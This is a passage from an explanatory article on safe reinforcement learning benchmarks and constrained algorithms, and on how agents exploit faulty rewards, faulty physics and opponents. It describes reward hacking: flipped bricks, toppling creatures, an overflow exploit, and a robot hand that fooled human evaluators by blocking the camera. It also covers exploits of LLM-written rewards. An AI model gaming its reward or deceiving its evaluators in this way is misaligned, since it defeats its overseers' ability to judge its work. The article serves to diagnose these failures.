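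CRAX has eight tasks at three levels. Some, such as Goal and Push, are inherited from Safety-Gymnasium. In the new ones, a humanoid walks under a low ceiling, a two-legged walker avoids danger zones on a path, a six-legged robot walks with some feet off the ground, and an arm reaches past hazards. Tomilin and colleagues made the inherited navigation tasks harder, so scores on them are not comparable with those from Safety-Gymnasium. As a check, they trained the Ant on the same velocity task in both suites. It reached a reward of about 3,000 in each, with a cost that hovered around 25, after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium.

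A second team moved Safety Gym's Goal task to MJX in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) and kept the limit of 25, which Safety-Gymnasium's experiments and CRAX also use. The same limit is stricter in longer episodes. CRAX episodes last 200 steps for the reaching arm and 2,000 for the velocity tasks. If each unsafe step counts as 1, the arm can be unsafe 12.5% of the time, but agents in the velocity tasks only 1.25%. In two CRAX tasks at level 1, agents trained without a constraint stay under 25, so passing those tasks is no evidence that a safety method works.

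### The Lagrangian method

Most safety algorithms add something to an ordinary training method, usually PPO or its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which also changes the policy in small steps. The Lagrangian method adds a multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable price on unsafe events:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure the average cost, $\hat J_C$.
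2. Update the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat J_C - d)\right)$, where $d$ is the cost limit and $\eta$ the step size.
3. Update the policy to increase the total of $r - \lambda c$, the reward minus the priced cost.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

Suppose the limit is 25, the measured cost is 40 and the step size is 0.01. The multiplier rises by $0.01 \times (40 - 25) = 0.15$. If it was 0.50, it becomes 0.65, and each unsafe step now cancels 0.65 points of reward. If the cost later falls to 20, the multiplier drops by 0.05 per update, which reduces the penalty for each unsafe step.

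The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but the multiplier may never settle. The parcel-robot example had three policies: a fast one with a reward of 100 and a cost of 40, a careful one with 80 and 20, and a parked one with 0 and 0. Suppose training always finds the best policy for the current multiplier. Starting from $\lambda = 0$, the robot drives fast for seven updates, until the multiplier reaches 1.05 and the careful policy scores higher. The multiplier then falls slowly until the fast policy is best again, and then it rises. From then on, the robot is fast after one update in four and careful after the other three. Its average cost is exactly 25, but whether the final policy is safe depends on when training stops.

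Real policies change more gradually, but *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a similar instability to the method's mathematics. For a fixed policy with average cost $c$, the multiplier is chosen to minimize $\lambda(d - c)$, which is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact minimum is at one end of the permitted range. Even when the cost estimate is perfect, the minimum is at zero if the cost is just under the limit $d$ and at the maximum if it is just over. Small steps soften these jumps, and the paper proposes a curved function whose minimum moves continuously.

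Ji and colleagues warn that a large step size causes oscillation and a small one slows training. They also tested a PID controller, a standard engineering device, which sets the multiplier from the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the latest rise. With their gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 and a cost limit of 25, a cost of 30 followed by 40 gives a multiplier of roughly $0.1 \times 15 + 0.01 \times 20 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.8$. If the cost then returns to 25, the first and last terms vanish and the multiplier drops to 0.2 at once. The ordinary method would start lowering it only after the cost fell below 25. In their experiments, the PID version spent less of its training far above the limit.

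### CPO, CRPO and action filters

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps no running multiplier. It solves a small optimization problem from scratch at each update:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^{\mathsf T}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_C - d) + b^{\mathsf T}\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12 \Delta^{\mathsf T} H \Delta \le \delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change to the network's weights, while $g$ and $b$ give the direction in which reward and cost rise fastest. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's behaviour, and $\delta$ caps that alteration. An update works as follows:

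1. Run the policy and estimate $g$, $b$ and the current cost.
2. Among the changes small enough to be allowed, find the one that raises reward most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit.
3. If no allowed change brings the cost within the limit, choose one that lowers the cost as much as possible.
4. Test the new policy on the collected data, and shorten the step if the predictions were wrong.

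If the cost is 40 and the largest allowed change lowers it by 6, CPO uses two updates only to reduce the cost, first to 34 and then to 28. The third could bring it to 22, so CPO can use part of that update to gain reward. In theory, the policy stays close to the limit throughout training. But CPO approximates reward and cost as straight lines near the current policy, and it also has to approximate the inverse of a huge matrix. Ji and colleagues note that these approximations can produce bad updates.

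CRPO is simpler. According to Tomilin and colleagues, it checks the estimated cost before each update, then takes a step that improves the reward if the cost is within the limit and a step that reduces the cost if it isn't. It therefore ignores reward completely at a measured cost of 40 and ignores cost at 24.

An action filter corrects a policy's actions without changing the policy itself. In a 2018 version by Gal Dalal and colleagues, a learned model predicts the effect of the next action, and the filter replaces an unsafe action with the closest one predicted to be safe. Suppose a robot's distance from a pillar after the next decision will be $0.30 - 0.25a$ metres, where $a$ is the forward drive between −1 and 1, and the designer requires at least 0.15 metres. If the policy proposes 0.9, the robot would end up 0.075 metres from the pillar, so the filter substitutes 0.6.

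Such a filter can prevent harm from the start of training if its predictions are good. But looking one decision ahead is not enough for a robot with a long stopping distance, so the filter has to keep it inside the viability kernel. Ray and colleagues add that filters can be sensitive to how the designer defines the actions. Neither their comparison nor the one in CRAX included a filter, so the scores below don't measure how well filters work.

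### CPO against the Lagrangian methods

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments. They used three random seeds, which means that they trained each agent three times from different random starting points. Training lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. They divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
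|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the excess cost, while CPO removed only about 40% of it. This contradicted the 2017 results, although Joshua Achiam was a lead author of both papers. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's performance to approximation errors and inferred that their environments were harder than earlier ones. They also left out a learned failure predictor used in the 2017 version of CPO, and they tuned every method by hand.

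The Lagrangian methods gained safety but lost most of the reward. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of what PPO earned. A robot that has not learned to walk rarely reaches a hazard, so Doggo's low constraint costs are weak evidence of caution. Doggo did learn to walk with CPO, earning 55% of PPO's reward, but it exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than it did with PPO.

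In 2023, Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own code. The table gives the reward and then the cost per episode, averaged over ten evaluations and several seeds, for Goal at level 1 and for HalfCheetah:

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, Point | 26.3 / 48.2 | 12.5 / 37.6 | 19.0 / 22.9 | 20.5 / 27.4 |
| Goal, Car | 32.6 / 58.9 | 14.6 / 9.8 | 27.5 / 27.3 | 26.2 / 40.7 |
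| Goal, Doggo | 43.1 / 57.1 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 7.9 / 17.3 | 12.7 / 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 7,014 / 933 | 3,025 / 0.0 | 2,952 / 25.2 | 2,738 / 5.7 |

CPO looks much better here. With Doggo, it earned more reward than either Lagrangian method and stayed well within the limit. Across the 20 navigation tasks at level 1, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on 14, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO each met it on 8. CPO is also built on TRPO, so PPO-Lagrangian's advantage may come as much from PPO as from the multiplier.

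CPO's poor reputation may also come partly from how it was implemented. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations on Goal with Point. Their own had a cost of about 27, while OpenAI's earlier code and a third version each had a cost of around 50. Because implementations of the same algorithm can differ this much, a single benchmark cannot settle which method is safer.

### The newest comparison

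CRAX provides the most thorough recent comparison, although it omits CPO. Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps with ten seeds, then averaged the final policy's results over 128 episodes. Besides methods already described, they tested P3O, which raises a penalty while the policy is over the limit, and FOCOPS, which solves a problem similar to CPO's without inverting a matrix. They also tested Sauté, which shows the agent how much of its safety budget remains. The middle columns again give reward and then cost, and the last one shows how many of the 24 combinations of task and level had a cost below 25:

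| Algorithm | Goal, level 1 | Goal, level 3 | Humanoid velocity, level 1 | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 / 100.4 | 25.7 / 192.7 | 5,376 / 1,153 | 12% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 / 24.9 | 7.0 / 18.8 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 96% |
| PPO with PID | 34.0 / 24.9 | 8.6 / 26.0 | 2,416 / 14.3 | 79% |
| P3O | 33.6 / 25.2 | 56.0 / 23.5 | 1,626 / 19.3 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 / 25.1 | 63.6 / 26.6 | 228 / 3.1 | 83% |
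| CRPO | 33.2 / 24.8 | 12.1 / 25.9 | 2,824 / 29.0 | 58% |
| Sauté | 33.9 / 94.0 | 52.7 / 191.0 | 2,867 / 480.5 | 25% |

In the easiest version of Goal, acting safely reduces reward very little. In one pair of episodes, the PPO agent drove through hazards and reached 33 goals, while the CRPO agent went around most of them and reached 31. The methods differ more clearly at the harder levels. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit most often but earned little reward at level 3. P3O had the highest reward among safe policies in 8 of the 24 cases, and FOCOPS did in 6.

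The percentage in the table's last column doesn't separate narrow failures from large ones, and it counts robots that hardly moved as safe. FOCOPS counts as unsafe on Goal at level 1 because its cost was 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian's only failure was a cost of 25.3. Five of the constrained methods count as safe on the task where the six-legged robot had to keep four feet off the ground, although they earned almost no reward.

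At level 3 of Goal, P3O and FOCOPS also earned more than twice as much reward as unconstrained PPO. PPO could have adopted any policy they found, so its lower reward must reflect poor training rather than the demands of the task. Training settings also mattered a great deal in the Push task, where Tomilin and colleagues reduced the maximum size of PPO's policy updates, a setting unrelated to safety. The rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS, while their costs stayed close to 25. The ranking in CRAX therefore partly reflects how well the default settings suited each method.

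The number of seeds also affects how precisely a score can be estimated. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the mean score with three seeds, compared with ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs had similar scores by chance, which made the estimate look more precise than it was. Three seeds were enough for Ray and colleagues to show a large difference in cost between CPO and the Lagrangian methods across 18 environments, but three are too few to reliably show a small difference on one task.

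All of these agents received exact sensor readings. When Tomilin and colleagues gave them camera images instead, the agents earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the limit. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even PPO without a constraint.

### What an average cost hides

A robot that brushes against an obstacle for 25 steps in every episode has an average cost of 25 per episode. So does a robot that touches nothing in nine episodes and spends 250 steps of the tenth in contact with a person. Both meet a limit of 25 on expected cost, so the limit cannot distinguish between them.

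*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports this kind of uneven distribution in a driving task that ran on the Bullet engine rather than MuJoCo. Six PPO-Lagrangian policies, from three seeds and two lengths of training, each drove 200 test episodes. Their average cost was 36.1. Only 20.8% of episodes exceeded the cost limit, but most of those (13.2% of all episodes) exceeded four times the limit. Adding signals from a model that interprets images and text made no detectable difference, with 12.7% of episodes still above four times the limit.

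Averaging can also hide oscillation during training. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training than CPO did both far above and far below the limit. A policy saved when it happened to be below the limit could look much safer than one saved shortly before or after.

Testing only the final policy also misses violations during training. On CRAX's humanoid velocity task, PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O all exceeded the cost limit during training but ended within it. P3O's cost averaged more than 25 above the limit per episode. Over 500 million steps, with episodes of at most 2,000 steps, that is more than 6 million speeding violations beyond what the limit allowed. These were harmless in a simulator, but they would matter a great deal to anyone training on a real robot.

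*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies report only the final policy's reward and cost. The cost rate was supposed to fill this gap, but Ray and colleagues admit that it can be the same for a stable and an unstable run. For example, a run of 10,000 episodes with a cost of 200 in each of the first 1,000 and 5 in each of the rest has an average cost of 24.5, so it passes, just like a run with a steady cost of 24.5.

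Tomilin and colleagues instead add up only the cost above the limit and express the average as a fraction of the limit, so the uneven run scores 0.7 and the steady one scores 0. But a run with a constant cost of 1 also scores 0, because their measure doesn't reflect how far below the limit a run stays. Ray and colleagues had rejected such measures because the same total cost usually means the same amount of danger, whether or not it is above a threshold. Papers could report both numbers instead of choosing one.

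Even a training run that meets the limit on average can involve a lot of harm. A limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 allows 250,000 of them over 10 million steps. Ray and colleagues doubted that the algorithms they tested could greatly reduce this number, because those algorithms discard old experience and have to keep running into hazards to keep learning to avoid them. Ray and colleagues considered methods that store experience or learn a model of the world more promising.

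### Stricter criteria and how they perform

A designer can limit the worst outcomes instead of the average, either by capping the probability of exceeding the limit or by capping the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over only the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%. For the robot with nine perfect episodes and one terrible one, that value is 250, far above the limit. The robot with a steady cost of 25 still passes.

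*SteinGate* (2026) proposes a training method that responds to the tail of the cost distribution, meaning its rare, high values. In experiments on Safety-Gymnasium, the method's cost stayed close to the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian remained above it for long periods and CPO was often close to it or over it. These results come from the method's own developers and conflict with CRAX, where PPO-Lagrangian kept to the limit most reliably. Differences in tuning, tasks and length of training could explain the disagreement. A cost that stays close to the limit still describes typical episodes, so tests of such methods should also report how often the worst episodes occur.

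Sauté is designed to train a policy that stays within its budget in almost every episode. The agent starts each episode with the full budget and observes how much is left. Once the budget runs out, it receives a penalty in place of its normal reward. An agent that has used 20 of its 25 points can therefore become more careful, which an agent that observes only its surroundings cannot do.

In CRAX, Sauté did not reliably meet its stricter definition of safety. It worked well for the reaching arm at level 1, where it earned the highest reward of any safe method, 176.6, with a cost of only 6.2. But on Goal it behaved almost like unconstrained PPO, with a cost of 94. Tomilin and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the setting for how the agent discounts its remaining budget. The cost fell to 0.2, but the reward fell to −0.6, so the robot had stopped pursuing its goals. A larger penalty also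 lowered the cost, to 12.2, but the reward was −11.2.

Other methods set the limit at zero. RESPO, for example, checks whether the agent can reach a state from which it can stay safe, an idea closely related to the viability kernel. These methods are hard to compare with ordinary ones. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) tests several algorithms on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, but RESPO still uses a limit of zero. The other agents can take 25 unsafe steps to earn more reward, so a lower reward for RESPO would not show that it is a worse algorithm.

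Stricter cost limits can greatly reduce reward, even with the Lagrangian method. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each, but lowering the limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it to 35 gained. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on which events count toward the cost. A limit of zero is reasonable for hitting a person, but it might prevent a robot from doing anything useful if brushing against a curtain also counts.

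If a policy stays within its budget in all 128 episodes of CRAX's standard evaluation, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the policy exceeds its budget in fewer than about 2.3% of episodes. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 episodes, and simulating them on Goal would take only about half a minute. Tomilin and colleagues have so far used this speed only to evaluate expected cost, and they list other definitions of safety as future work.

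## Agents that exploit faulty rewards, faulty physics and other agents

Benchmark scores are only meaningful if the reward describes the task, the simulator computes the motion correctly and any other agents behave roughly as they did in training. If one of these conditions fails, a policy can earn a high score without doing the task, or a policy that seemed reliable can collapse. These failures can look alike on video, since a robot may flail, fall over or shoot across the floor in any of these cases. But the designer needs to know which condition failed to decide whether to rewrite the reward, repair the physics or retrain the policy against a tougher opponent.

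### Correct physics, wrong reward

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm in MuJoCo to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and a gripper with three fingers, and it had 7.5 seconds, or 150 decisions, to finish. When the agent earned reward only for a completed stack, it learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping:

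| Step | Condition | Reward per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | One brick sits on the other | 1 |

The agent solved the full task only after the researchers added two more reward terms. One rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick, and the other rose smoothly as the held brick approached its target.

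Several versions of the reward failed. The grasp term relied on the assumption that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper. In one version, the program measured the brick's position from the wrong reference point, so the agent could collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick. A point on the underside of a brick, for example, rises when the brick turns over, even if the arm doesn't lift it. In another version, the agent picked up the brick but gripped it in a way that made stacking impossible.

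In a third version, the agent kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 decisions remain, placing the brick takes 10 decisions without any reward, and a failed attempt earns nothing afterwards. Holding the brick earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. A successful attempt earns 90, so trying to stack is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds more than about 28% of the time. An agent that is still learning to stack will usually do worse than that, so training pushes it towards holding the brick, and it gets little practice at stacking.

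One form of shaping avoids this trap. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that scores progress in each state and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the task reward. When the discounted terms are added up over an episode, each state's score cancels against the next term. If $\Phi$ is zero once the episode has ended, only the score of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every policy. The extra reward can therefore speed up learning but cannot change which policy is best. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a score of 0.25 for holding the brick, each further decision spent holding it earns −0.0025 instead of 0.25.

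Popov and colleagues found another way to rely less on shaping. They started episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack the bricks, so the agent often began close to the goal. The agent then learned the task within a million decisions, with a reward only for a finished stack. This only helps if somebody already has such a controller or can demonstrate the task.

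Rewards for movement have long failed in similar ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the highest-scoring designs with random changes. The score, called the fitness function, does the same job as a reward. In 1994, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, which converted their height into speed. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

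Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground, and some creatures did nearly ten times as well as before. These were long poles with heavy blocks on top, which toppled headfirst and swung their feet into the air without jumping. In both experiments the creatures obeyed the laws of physics, so a real tower of blocks could have earned the same kind of score.

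### Rewards from human judgements

Some tasks are easy to recognize but hard to describe in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a neural network to predict what people would approve of, and used its predictions as the reward. The process has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in the simulator and learns to maximize the predicted reward.
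2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
3. The reward network adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

If $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}},$$

where each sum runs over one clip. If the predicted totals are 3 and 2, the person should choose the first clip about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the figure to about 71%.

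OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. But the method failed in a grasping task. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators misjudged depth in the flat image, and the agent earned reward for it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

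Christiano and colleagues found that people need to keep comparing clips throughout training, because otherwise the agent can exploit weaknesses in the learned reward. Continued comparisons help when the person can see that the reward network is wrong. They would not have helped with the robot hand, because an evaluator who believed it was holding the object would have approved of the next clip too.

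### Rewards written by language models

More recently, researchers have asked language models to write the reward as program code. The best-known system, Eureka, uses GPT-4 to propose reward functions and runs an evolutionary search over hundreds of candidates, testing them in a GPU simulator, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026). *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey, reports that Eureka designed better rewards than humans for robots with a range of bodies. The survey describes it as reasonable to expect language models to do this well, because reward code for simulated robots is already on the internet. That code would help less with an unusual robot or a hazard that nobody has written code for.

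A language model that writes reward functions can make the same mistakes as Popov and colleagues. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes how generated rewards go wrong and proposes diagnostic checks to catch the errors while the model revises its code. The paper's generated rewards generally lack the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so they can change which policy is best. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, warns that each added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

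Language models also make factual errors about the task. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) describes such hallucinations as frequent and tries to reduce them without human help by having the model map out the steps of the task before it writes any reward code. Without a person watching, however, exploits can go unnoticed. Krcah's somersaulting poles looked like a tenfold improvement until he watched them, and an automatic search has no such check unless someone builds one in.

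Searching over many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose that 1% of generated rewards lead to a policy that gets an undeservedly high score in the final comparison. In a search over 300 independent candidates, the chance of at least one such reward is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. The search would then tend to choose that candidate for its high score. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, but a designer should at least watch the winning policy and measure its safety with a metric that the search did not use.

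### Correct reward, wrong physics

Sims also tried to breed swimmers. His simulator used a simple Euler method to turn accelerations into movement, and its errors could build up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which shot them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The score rewarded what Sims wanted this time, which was fast swimming, but the simulator's errors gave the creatures energy that their muscles hadn't produced.

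A mass on a spring with no friction shows how this can happen. The mass swings back and forth at an angular frequency $\omega$, and its energy should never change. The explicit Euler method updates both position and velocity from their old values:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n,$$

where $h$ is the time step. The energy per kilogram is $E = \tfrac12(v^2 + \omega^2x^2)$. Putting the new values into this formula gives

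$$E_{n+1} = \tfrac12\left[(v_n - h\omega^2x_n)^2 + \omega^2(x_n + hv_n)^2\right] = (1 + \omega^2h^2)\,E_n,$$

because the terms containing $x_nv_n$ cancel. The energy therefore grows at every step, whatever the mass is doing.

If $\omega$ is 10 radians per second and $h$ is 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 1% per step. After one second (100 steps), it is $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$ times its original value, and after ten seconds it is nearly 21,000 times. At 30 radians per second, the energy grows about 5,500-fold in one second, so a creature that twitches quickly can gain far more energy than one that moves slowly.

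Other integration methods treat the same oscillator very differently with the same time step:

| Method | Energy after one second, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 2.7 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | Varies between about 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 0.999999 |
| Fully implicit Euler | 0.37 |

Semi-implicit Euler, MuJoCo's basic method, makes the energy oscillate but not grow, as long as $h$ is less than $2/\omega$. Runge–Kutta loses a tiny amount of energy. The fully implicit method prevents spurious energy gains by removing energy that the system should keep, so a robot that relies on a springy leg would look worse than it is. MuJoCo's developers leave out explicit Euler because they consider the semi-implicit version strictly better. *Mechanical Models II*, the manual for the ArtiSynth simulator, lists both and describes the semi-implicit one as conserving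 more energy.

Semi-implicit Euler still has this problem in some models. MuJoCo's complicated pendulum diverges under it, and so does an ellipsoid rolling down a slope, because fast-spinning bodies of uneven shape can gain energy. MuJoCo's implicit methods simulate the ellipsoid well. For systems that should conserve energy, MuJoCo's developers found Runge–Kutta more accurate and stable than the single-step methods, even when those used time steps a quarter as long. However, a single-step method that treats strong drag or damping implicitly can be much more stable than Runge–Kutta. In September 2026, the developers added a method that stays stable with stiff springs at much longer time steps, though it adds some damping.

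A designer can also accidentally let a simulation create energy from nothing. MuJoCo lets users define damping with a polynomial in the velocity $v$, but does not check that the resulting force slows the joint. With the formula $v - v|v|$, a joint moving at 0.5 units per second meets resistance, but one moving at 2 units per second gets a push in its direction of motion. A reward for speed would give an agent an incentive to exploit this push.

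### Exploits of collisions, arithmetic and missing data

Lehman and colleagues also describe a case in which Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. The long time step let their bottom cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. This free energy made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum robot size and changed how the simulator chose the time step.

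For safety testing, the most worrying example involves the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and a controller sets the pressure on two drums attached to it. In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design the controller and scored it partly by the mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He got nearly perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The program could only store forces up to a certain size, and larger numbers rolled over to zero, so the controllers had evolved to create a force large enough to be recorded as zero.

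Such cases still occur. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathered 26 newer ones, 16 of which the researchers involved recounted for the first time. They include agents playing hide-and-seek in MuJoCo that repeatedly exploited errors in its physics. *Physical AI* (2026) lists several errors in current engines that reinforcement learning can exploit: bodies that overlap, sudden pushes from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. The time step, the collision shapes, the solver's precision and the softness of contacts determine which of these errors an agent can find.

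The strongest recent results come from learned simulators, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict a robot's next state. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tests such simulators for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. In a pilot experiment, the networks were trained on 10,000 rows of data in which the robot never fell, and they predicted new recordings of the same kind accurately. Policies trained inside the single-network versions fell in at most one of 512 episodes simulated by the network. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes run in a physics simulator.

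The networks had no examples of falls to learn from. Even when given the robot's true recent history, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the policy from the original research. The recordings covered only 21 velocity commands, and just 12.8% of the commands used in training were close to one of them. Broader recordings that include falls might therefore help a great deal. But if a designer had used a constrained algorithm to limit falls, it would have registered almost none during training and had nothing to correct.

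### Checks for simulator errors

The simplest check is to run the same policy with a smaller time step. The time between decisions has to stay the same, because otherwise the agent would also react faster. For HalfCheetah, this means 10 time steps of 0.005 seconds per decision instead of 5 of 0.01 seconds. A large change in average reward or cost suggests that the policy depends on numerical error. In the spring example, halving the time step reduces the energy after one second from 2.7 times its original value to about 1.6 times. But this check would probably have missed Feldt's overflow, because a smaller time step doesn't reduce the force that causes it.

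An energy audit compares the energy a robot has gained with the work its motors have done. If nothing else pushes the robot, then

$$E_{\text{end}} - E_{\text{start}} \le \sum_t h\,\tau_t^{\mathsf T} v_t,$$

where $E$ is the energy of motion plus the energy stored in height and springs, and $\tau_t$ and $v_t$ are the motor torques and joint velocities. Friction and damping can only remove energy. If the motors do 10 joules of work and the robot gains 14, at least 4 joules came from somewhere they shouldn't have. Soft contacts can store energy for a moment and give it back, so the audit should cover whole strides instead of single time steps. It would expose Sims's swimmers and Cheney's vibrating robots, but not an object that passes through a thin wall, which gains no energy.

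Running the policy in a second engine can catch many kinds of errors, provided that the engines differ in whatever causes the error. The robotics engine DART, for example, also uses semi-implicit Euler, according to DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*, so an error caused by that method could appear in both DART and MuJoCo. A policy can also fail in the second engine for an innocent reason, such as slightly different friction, so a failure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an exploit.

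*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) proposes a more precise method, a program called SIMUGUARD. It records the motor commands, object positions and contacts at every physics step, and flags any object that starts moving faster than gravity or contact with the robot could make it move. It then replays the episode exactly and runs it again with one simulation setting changed. If the outcome changes, that setting probably determined it. SIMUGUARD needs a simulator that can reproduce an episode exactly, so it would be harder to use with MuJoCo Warp on a GPU.

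Simulator errors can make a policy look less safe than it is, as well as safer. SIMUGUARD tested more than ten robot-control models, including some that choose actions from images and written instructions, and found frequent failures caused by the simulator. The policy put an object in the right place, and the simulator threw it out again. The error occurred within a single physics step, between two video frames, so a viewer would see a can fly away but not what launched it.

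### Opponents that exploit a policy

A policy trained with a sound reward and accurate physics can still fail badly when another agent behaves unexpectedly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for such failures in two-player MuJoCo games between simulated robots. Other researchers had trained the players for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent. Each player observed its own joints and contact forces, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

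Gleave and colleagues took one trained player, the victim, and stopped it from learning. The victim then became part of the opponent's environment, so training an opponent to beat it was an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They trained the opponent with PPO for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The opponent received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. It could play the victim any number of times but had no access to the internals of the victim's network. Training took about 8 hours on four processor cores.

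In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and another humanoid tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner. An adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The obvious explanation was that the strange pose confused the runner, and Gleave and colleagues tested this by hiding it. They gave the runner a fixed reading for the opponent's position, typical of the start of a game, and changed nothing else. The blocker's win rates were:

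| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | About 1% |

When the runner couldn't see, it did worse against a normal blocker but won 99% of games against the adversary. Blindness would not have helped the runner if the adversary had been winning by getting in the way, so the runner had been losing because of how its network responded to what it observed.

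Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the victims reliably. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and two sumo games, though they won up to half the games in a penalty shootout. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and found that the adversary produced patterns even less like those of a normal game than random movement did.

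The attack did not always work so well. In humanoid sumo, a player loses if it falls, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, fewer than normal opponents did. The attack was much weaker still when both players had the four-legged Ant body. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer values in the victim's observations, 15 for the Ant compared with 24 for the humanoid. However, a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

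### Training against the adversary

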